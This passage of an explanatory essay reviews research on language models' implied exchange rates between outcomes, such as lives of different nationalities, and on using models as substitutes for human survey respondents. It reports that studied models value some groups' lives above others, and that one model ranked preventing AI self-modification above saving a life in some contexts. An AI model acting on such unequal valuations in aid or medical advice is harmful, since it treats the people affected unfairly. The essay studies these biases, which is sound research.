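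Trhlik and colleagues calculated exchange rates by dividing one outcome's utility by another's, then compared the rates across the five contexts. For a typical pair of outcomes, the highest rate was 2.47 times the lowest. This figure is the average of the five models' medians, which ranged from 1.69 for Llama 3.1 8B to 3.68 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The rate between money and human life varied by a factor of about 1.9.

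The factor of 2.47 covers all pairs of outcomes, most of which do not compare lives with lives, and a ratio of utilities is not a number of people. It therefore does not mean that a rate of ten lives for one would become 25 for one. If saving a person in one region has a utility of 2 and saving a person in another has a utility of 1, the ratio is 2, but on the logarithmic curves the gap of 1 corresponds to about 3 lives for one if the slope is 1 and about 55 if it is 0.25. Some of the variation is noise, since the largest of five uncertain estimates will exceed the smallest even if nothing has changed. Between two contexts, the typical factor was 1.55.

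Some changes were still large enough to reverse a moral priority. In six of the seven regions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing AI self-modification above preventing one death when it was writing a school essay. It did so in two regions when writing a video script, and in no region in the other three contexts.

In a separate test, the same researchers asked five language models which of two countries had better "vibes" or was more democratic, among other questions. For Llama 3.3 70B, changing the context significantly altered the results in 22 of 60 comparisons, while rephrasing the question did so in 3 of 30. All five models favored richer countries more when the question had no added context than they did on average across the contexts. The question without context, which most studies treat as the baseline, therefore also influences the answers.

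### Do the rates predict what a model does?

A ten-to-one rate would be alarming in software that distributes medicine if the software acted on it. Mazeika and colleagues tested whether models' decisions matched their utilities by asking open questions, such as which painting in a museum a model would save from a fire. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60 percent of the time. nostalgebraist objected that no painting was in danger and that a model could easily tell. Mazeika replied that what language models say is effectively what they do. This is partly right, because a chatbot's advice can do real harm. But an answer to a quiz is still a stated preference, and it may differ from the advice the model would give someone in a real emergency.

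Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether models work harder for outcomes they prefer. They first fitted utilities to the choices of seven recent models, including GPT-5.4 mini, DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2.5. Many of the outcomes involved saving some number of people of a given religion or nationality, or animals of a given species. The utilities predicted about 94 percent of the choices not used in the fitting, so newer models also have orderly rankings like those in GPT-4o's answers.

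Each model then wrote essays, translations, summaries of grant proposals and reports on technical failures. It was told that if the work won a competition, a sponsor would pay for a certain outcome. That outcome came from the top third of the model's ranking in one version and from the bottom third in the other. Three other language models compared the two pieces of work without knowing which outcome each was written for.

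Work that models did for outcomes they preferred won 51.2 percent of the comparisons, which is no different from chance. It should have won clearly more than half if those outcomes had motivated the models. The test could detect better work, because telling a model how important it was to perform well raised the share to 76.8 percent. Models also wrote worse when success would lead to something harmful. But the prospect of saving 1,000 human lives produced no better work than a competition with no stated reward.

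A person who cared ten times as much about one group as about another would probably make more effort for it, so this is good evidence that the utilities don't work like human desires. They could still affect a model's choices, though. A model could favour one nationality when it allocates medicine without writing a better essay to help that nationality. Zhou and Ackerman cite a study by Slama and colleagues in which models' preferences predicted which donations they recommended and what they refused to do, but had mixed effects or none on how well they performed other tasks.

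The exchange rates are therefore most likely to matter when a model's task resembles the original question, such as advising on which of two groups should receive aid. Even then, the instructions, the details of the case and any chance to reason could change the answer. A direct test would be to give models realistic aid decisions that differ only in the recipients' nationality and check whether the size of each model's bias matches its fitted exchange rate.

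### Where the rates could come from

Human writing is one likely source of these rates. Mazeika and colleagues found that more capable models had more similar utilities, even when different companies had made them, and suspected that this was because their training text overlapped. Arctotherium's results fit this explanation, since DeepSeek V3.1, a Chinese model, and GPT-5, an American one, had nearly the same rates by race. Charity appeals, for instance, often describe people in poorer countries as in urgent need of rescue, and a model could learn from them to associate saving those people with doing good, even if no appeal states that one life is worth more than another.

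Companies also train models on human feedback after this first stage. If they reward a model for avoiding insults to disadvantaged groups, it may come to favor those groups whenever it has to choose between people. Arctotherium thought only Grok's near-equality was deliberate, but the main evidence was that it matched Musk's known views. Later training can change a model's utilities. When Mazeika and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on the votes of a simulated citizens' assembly, its agreement with the assembly on new questions rose from 73.2 to 90.6 percent.

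The wording of the question must account for part of the result, because the rates fell so far when nostalgebraist changed it. These explanations are compatible, since a model could pick up faint associations from text and a forced choice could turn them into a consistent verdict. Researchers could separate the causes by asking a model the same questions, in both wordings, before and after its later training. If the ranking appeared only after that training, human text alone could not explain it.

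A fitted rate may also combine several sets of preferences. In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) asked seven open models which of two Moral Machine characters a car should sacrifice. GPT-OSS 20B sacrificed the male athlete rather than the male executive, and the executive rather than the old woman, but strongly preferred to sacrifice the old woman rather than the athlete. The researchers found more of these cycles than random variation around a single ranking could explain. Mazeika and colleagues may have found so few because many of their outcomes were far apart in value, while the Moral Machine's characters are much closer.

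Chawla and colleagues could often predict the choices better by assuming that a model switches between several internally consistent rankings. They suggest that the rankings come from the conflicting values of the millions of people who wrote the training text and those who gave feedback. For the Moral Machine characters, one ranking was enough to predict Gemma 4 31B's choices, whereas about five were needed for DeepSeek-R1 14B.

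An exchange rate can be meaningless when a model mixes two ways of choosing. Suppose a model saves people from X in 60 of every 100 runs, however many people are in each group, and saves the larger group in the other 40. It will choose one person from X over a thousand from Y in most runs, and no number of people from Y would make it choose the two groups equally often. Yet it is impartial in 40 of every 100 runs. A user who asks the question once will see only one of the two ways of choosing.

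## Language models as substitutes for human respondents

Language models may have picked up their preferences from human writing and feedback, as Chawla and colleagues suggest. If so, a model's choices might be evidence of what people value, and researchers could learn about human principles without running a survey. Psychologists and economists have begun to test whether models answer as human respondents would, and they disagree about the results.

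### Choosing between two lives

The best evidence in favour comes from choices about people's own lives. In *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs*, Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and a broadly representative sample of Americans the same pairs of life stories. They wanted to know whether the model's choices carry statistical information about human preferences, regardless of what, if anything, the model understands.

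The pairs came from 28 stories, each describing a whole life in three to five paragraphs. One is about a folk musician who tours with her brothers, collects cowboy boots and dies of meningitis. For each pair, a program randomly set each person's age at death between 60 and 90, and their income within a third of what was typical for their job. It sometimes added a sentence about good health or hardship at work. Respondents answered "Which life would you prefer for yourself?" and could not say the two lives were equally good.

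The researchers surveyed people in March and April 2025 and excluded anyone who rushed or failed checks for AI use. They weighted the remaining sample, 29,748 choices by 2,907 people, to match American adults by age, gender, race, education and income. They gave GPT-5.4 the same pairs and told it that it was an adult American. It answered each pair once with a single letter and once after reasoning.

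Two people who saw the same pair chose the same life 61 percent of the time. GPT-5.4 agreed with a person about 66 percent of the time when it answered immediately and 68 percent when it reasoned first. GPT-5.4's answer therefore predicts a person's choice better than another person's answer does.

Abdel Haq and colleagues also compared the value of particular features of a life in people's choices and in the model's. They estimated how strongly each feature affected choices, then divided by the effect of income. For example, if a 10 percent longer life affects people's choices as much as a 30 percent higher income, the value of longevity is 3. The division is necessary because GPT-5.4 answers more consistently than people, which inflates the estimated effect of every feature on its choices. The table shows how far the model's values were from people's.

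| | GPT-5.4, immediate answer | GPT-5.4, after reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Value of a longer life | 44% higher | 126% higher |
| Weight on hardship at work | 32% lower | 75% higher |

Only the difference of 126 percent is clearly too large to be due to chance. But the estimates are so imprecise that the true value of the 44 percent figure could be anywhere from about zero to 90 percent. The study therefore doesn't show that the model and people value longevity equally. Human answers about good health and the era of a person's birth were too noisy for a useful comparison.

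GPT-5.4 matched people better on the parts of the stories that the program did not vary, such as family, career and hobbies. The value people placed on each of the 28 stories accounted for 84 percent of the variation in the values from the model's immediate answers, and 58 percent after reasoning. Reasoning made the model slightly better at predicting choices but worse at matching people's values. Abdel Haq and colleagues suggest that people trade income against longevity more by feeling than by deliberation. Smaller models did worse. For example, GPT-4o mini valued a longer life 72 percent less than people did.

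These were preferences about one's own life, not moral verdicts. A woman who would rather live to 85 than to 65 can still think that a hospital should ignore age when it has one ventilator and two patients. Her choice for herself doesn't raise the question of impartiality between people, because nobody else loses anything. Anyone who argues for age-based priority as a way to save the most life-years needs to know how much people value additional years. The results are relevant to that question, but they cannot show whether people accept the argument.

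### Predicting people without reproducing their disagreement

A model can predict individuals better than another person does and still know nothing about how people differ. Suppose that 70 percent of people choose life A and 30 percent choose life B. A program that always answers A will agree with a randomly chosen person 70 percent of the time. Two randomly chosen people agree only if both choose A or both choose B, which happens

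0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58

of the time. The program wins by 12 percentage points although it has never heard of anyone who prefers B.

The life-story results fit this pattern. People split 71 to 29 on average, so a program that always picked the majority's choice would have matched a person's choice about 71 percent of the time, slightly more often than GPT-5.4 did. Some of the 29 percent were only wavering, since people shown the same pair four weeks later made the same choice 74 percent of the time. After allowing for this inconsistency, the researchers estimated that the true split averaged 80 to 20, and that GPT-5.4 correctly inferred the majority's preference for 86 percent of pairs when it answered immediately and 92 percent when it reasoned. The margins of error are more than 20 points.

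The model's own answers hardly varied. When it saw a pair twice and answered immediately, it made the same choice about 92 percent of the time. Based on the study's estimate of the model's randomness, 100 runs on one pair would split about 96 to 4. A researcher who treated those runs as 100 Americans would find near-unanimity where real Americans split 71 to 29 on average. Models gave a similarly narrow range of answers when they chose between kidney patients. Mistaking this narrow range for human agreement can be a serious error in research on moral principles, because researchers often want to know how many people reject age-based priority.

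One way to try to restore the variety is to tell the model whom to imitate. Abdel Haq and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 each respondent's age, gender, marital status and number of children, and in another version also the respondent's attitudes to money, risk, hardship and long life. Many of the model's choices changed, but they did not move closer to the respondents' choices overall. With all this information, agreement rose from 66 to 68 percent when the model answered immediately and fell from 68 to 67 percent when it reasoned first. The researchers point out that much of the training text contains little information about who wrote it, so a model may have had few chances to learn which people hold which preferences.

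### Thirty reworded scenarios

In 2023, Dillion and colleagues found that GPT-3.5's ratings of short moral scenarios were almost identical to people's, which encouraged the idea that models could stand in for participants. In *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, Schröder and colleagues (2025) changed a few words in each of 30 such scenarios so that the meaning changed a great deal. For example, a campaign to release "wrongfully convicted prisoners" became one to release "rightfully convicted prisoners", and a person who found an expensive briefcase tried to locate its key instead of its owner.

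The researchers randomly assigned 374 Americans to rate either the original or the reworded scenarios from −4 (extremely unethical) to +4 (extremely ethical). They then asked four models for ratings, ten times each. One was Centaur, a version of Llama 3.1 70B further trained on data from psychological experiments. According to Neuroscience News, its developers claimed it could simulate human behaviour across 160 tasks.

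| | Correlation with people, original scenarios | Correlation with people, reworded scenarios | Average change in rating after rewording |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.97 | 0.46 | 0.75 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.99 | 0.53 | 0.42 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.99 | 0.64 | 1.18 |
| Centaur | 0.99 | 0.61 | 1.25 |
| People | – | – | 2.20 |

Schröder and colleagues conclude that language models generalise from similar wording rather than similar meaning. People's average rating of a campaign for prisoners fell from 2.60 to −1.35 when the scenario was changed to make the prisoners guilty instead of innocent, while GPT-4o mini's rating only fell from 3.86 to 3.81. People disapproved of setting traps for stray cats (−2.78) but mildly approved of setting them for rats (1.24), while GPT-4o mini disapproved of both.

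The fall in the correlations somewhat exaggerates the failure, because the original scenarios were too easy. People's average ratings of them mostly lay near +3 or −3, so a program that rated every good act +4 and every bad act −4 could also have reached a correlation close to 0.99. Many of the reworded scenarios fell in the middle of the scale, where a high correlation requires finer judgments. The early, optimistic correlations were therefore weaker evidence than they seemed, and a model that rates freeing the guilty as favorably as freeing the innocent has still failed.

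A model's ratings can also correlate highly with people's while differing greatly on how good or bad something is. Matthew Grizzard and his colleagues compared two OpenAI models' predictions with the ratings of 940 people for 60 situations. The correlation was high, but the predictions and ratings clearly differed for 52 of the 60, according to Ohio State University's *Study Shows ChatGPT Cannot Reliably Mirror Human Moral Judgment* (2026). Correlation ignores scale, so if a model's ratings were always exactly twice as extreme as people's, the correlation would still be 1.

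Models also make the opposite mistake of changing their verdicts too easily. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026), retelling a situation from a different perspective reversed the verdicts of four models in 21 to 27 percent of cases. A good substitute for a human respondent would have to change its answer in the same cases as people, so a test must include both rewordings that change people's answers and rewordings that don't.

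All four models in the rewording test are now old, and none reasoned before answering. A current model might well notice that the prisoners are guilty. Llama and Centaur already responded to the new wording more than the two OpenAI models did, but often not in the way people did. The study is therefore more useful as a guide to testing models than as evidence of what current ones can do.

### Predicting how people divide

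Researchers can ask a model what percentage of a group would choose each answer, rather than asking it to play one person. *SimBench* did this with most of its 45 models, using questions from 20 datasets, including the Moral Machine. For models trained further after pretraining, the percentages they estimated were much more accurate than the probabilities they assigned to each answer.

The score compares the model's estimate with a guess that people split evenly. In its simplest form it is

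S = 100 × [1 − (model's distance from people) / (even split's distance from people)],

where the distance between two sets of percentages is half the sum of the differences. If people split 70 to 30, an even split is 20 points away. A model that estimates 80 to 20 is 10 points away and scores 50. A model that expects everyone to choose A is 30 points away and scores −50. This is the same program that beat a random person at predicting individuals, and here it does worse than knowing nothing.

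The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 40.8, and ten models scored below zero. Larger models did better, but extra reasoning made little difference. Models were better at predicting opinions in ordinary surveys than choices in the Moral Machine. *SimBench* relates this to a gap between what models say they value and what they do. That explanation doesn't fit the Moral Machine very well, because its users only said what an imaginary car should do. A simpler possible explanation is that a crash combines many features, so a model has to predict how people weigh them against each other.

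*SimBench* compared 13 models before and after the training that turns a raw language model into an assistant. The training raised scores by up to 40 points on questions where people largely agreed, but the benefit shrank as disagreement grew, and scores fell on the most divisive questions. The effect turned negative at an entropy of about 0.8, on a scale where 0 means that everyone agrees and 1 means that the answers are evenly spread. For a question with two options, this is a split of about 76 to 24. The hard kidney pairs, on which people split almost evenly, are well above 0.8.

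*SimBench* offers a plausible explanation. In its first stage of training, a model learns to predict whatever people wrote, including minority opinions. Later training rewards the answer that raters like best, so the model learns to concentrate on one response. The Decoder's *Making AI chatbots helpful weakens their ability to simulate human behavior* describes another large study, which found that later training made models worse at simulating people and that the harm grew with each new generation. Larger models may therefore contain more information about people but become worse at imitating them through later training.

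### Memorised results and missing people

A model may also give the right answer because the answer was in its training data. The Moral Machine's results appeared in 2018, and articles about them report that users favoured the young. A model that predicts this preference may only be repeating the published finding, in which case its answers add nothing to the original survey, however many respondents it simulates.

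Abdel Haq and colleagues avoided this problem by questioning GPT-5.4 before they published the human results, so it could not have read them. *SimBench* uses older, public data and argues that models are unlikely to have memorised it. Its main reasons are that web-scraping tools cannot easily read the specialised file formats of the raw data, and that a model that had memorised the answers would score far higher than 60, the best score any model achieved on a well-known set of American opinion surveys. These are good reasons to doubt that models memorised exact percentages. They are less reassuring about the Moral Machine, because a model could learn which side most people took from a news article, without seeing the raw data.

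A model could fail the rewording test because it repeats a memorised rating that no longer fits the changed meaning, or because it gives too little weight to the new words. The second could happen even if the model had not been trained on the original scenario. Researchers could separate the two explanations by writing entirely new scenarios with no twist in them. A model would do badly on these if it relied on memory, but well if its only fault was giving too little weight to changed words.

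Even a model that has memorised no results has learned more from some people than from others, because some people write a great deal online, others write nothing, and a popular article may appear in hundreds of copies. Awad and colleagues could at least give more weight to the older Americans in their data, because those users had stated their ages, but nobody can do the same for billions of web pages whose writers are unknown.

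This affects how well models predict the answers of particular groups. *Scientists tested AI’s moral compass* (Dolan, 2026) describes research which found that models tend to overestimate the moral concerns of people in Western countries and underestimate those of people elsewhere. In *SimBench*, scores fell when models predicted the answers of a specific group instead of the general population. The fall was largest for groups defined by how religious they were (9.9 points) and smallest for those defined by age (1.5) and gender (1.2). These falls are probably larger than usual because *SimBench* used the questions on which groups differed most.

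The small figure for age is encouraging, but it comes from opinion surveys, not dilemmas about whose life to save. In Huang and colleagues' ventilator study, older respondents who did not do the veil exercise were much less willing than younger ones to favour the younger patient. A model that gives one answer for "an adult American" cannot represent both groups, and a model that predicts older people's political opinions may still fail to predict their reluctance to favour a younger patient for a ventilator.

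### Checking a model against people

Schröder and colleagues think that psychologists should not use models as participants, while Abdel Haq and colleagues recommend using them to complement human data. They differ less in practice, because both require researchers to check models against people's answers. The main issue is how far a successful check applies to new questions. Schröder and colleagues argue that a model's success on one set of questions gives no theoretical reason to expect success on different ones, so every new use needs its own check.

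If that is right, models can save work only when a few human answers can represent many similar ones. Suppose a researcher wants to know how Americans over 60 would decide 1,000 dilemmas between a younger and an older patient. With about 100 people per dilemma, she could estimate the percentage choosing each patient to within about 10 points, but she would need 100,000 answers. She could instead ask people about 100 of the dilemmas, chosen at random, and compare their 10,000 answers with a model's estimates. If the estimates were close, she would have some reason to trust the model on the other 900.

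For the check to work, the researcher must recruit Americans over 60, not whoever is easiest to find. She must keep their answers unpublished until she has questioned the model. She should compare the model's estimated percentages with the actual ones, because a model that predicts only the majority's choice would look successful by most other measures. Some pairs of dilemmas should differ by a few important words and others only by unimportant ones, to test whether the model's estimates change when people's answers do.

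The check must also use the same answer options as the real study. A model that correctly predicts forced choices may fail when people can ask for a coin toss, which models seldom chose for kidney patients even though many people did. An equality option can, however, greatly change a model's answers, as when GPT-4o's ranking of countries vanished once it could answer "No preference". A check without such an option would not show whether the model can predict how many people believe in impartiality.

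A check is valid only for the version of the model that passed it. Abdel Haq and colleagues used a date-stamped version of GPT-5.4 because companies can change a model without notice. Schröder and colleagues advise researchers to record the exact prompt, version and settings, and to try several models.

If the model's errors are consistent, the researcher can use the human answers to correct its estimates. For instance, if the model overstates support for the younger patient by 8 points on average in the 100 dilemmas that people answered, she can subtract 8 points from its average for the other 900. The correction would not tell her which individual estimates were wrong, and it would no longer apply if she switched to a different kind of dilemma, such as one with a self-driving car.

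Accurate predictions may not be enough when the answers will shape a policy. *SimBench* warns that replacing people with models could deny marginalised groups the chance to influence decisions that affect them. This risk matters little to a psychologist who only wants to describe opinion, but a kidney exchange that consulted a model instead of the public would have a much weaker claim to be following the public's choices. Patients could reasonably complain that nobody had asked them, even if the model had predicted their answers correctly.

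Both groups of researchers think models can be used more safely to prepare surveys. Before paying thousands of people, a researcher could test her dilemmas on a model to find ambiguous wording, or to see which features seem to affect choices enough to be worth varying. She might mistakenly drop a feature that people care about, so she would still want to try the questions on a small group of people.
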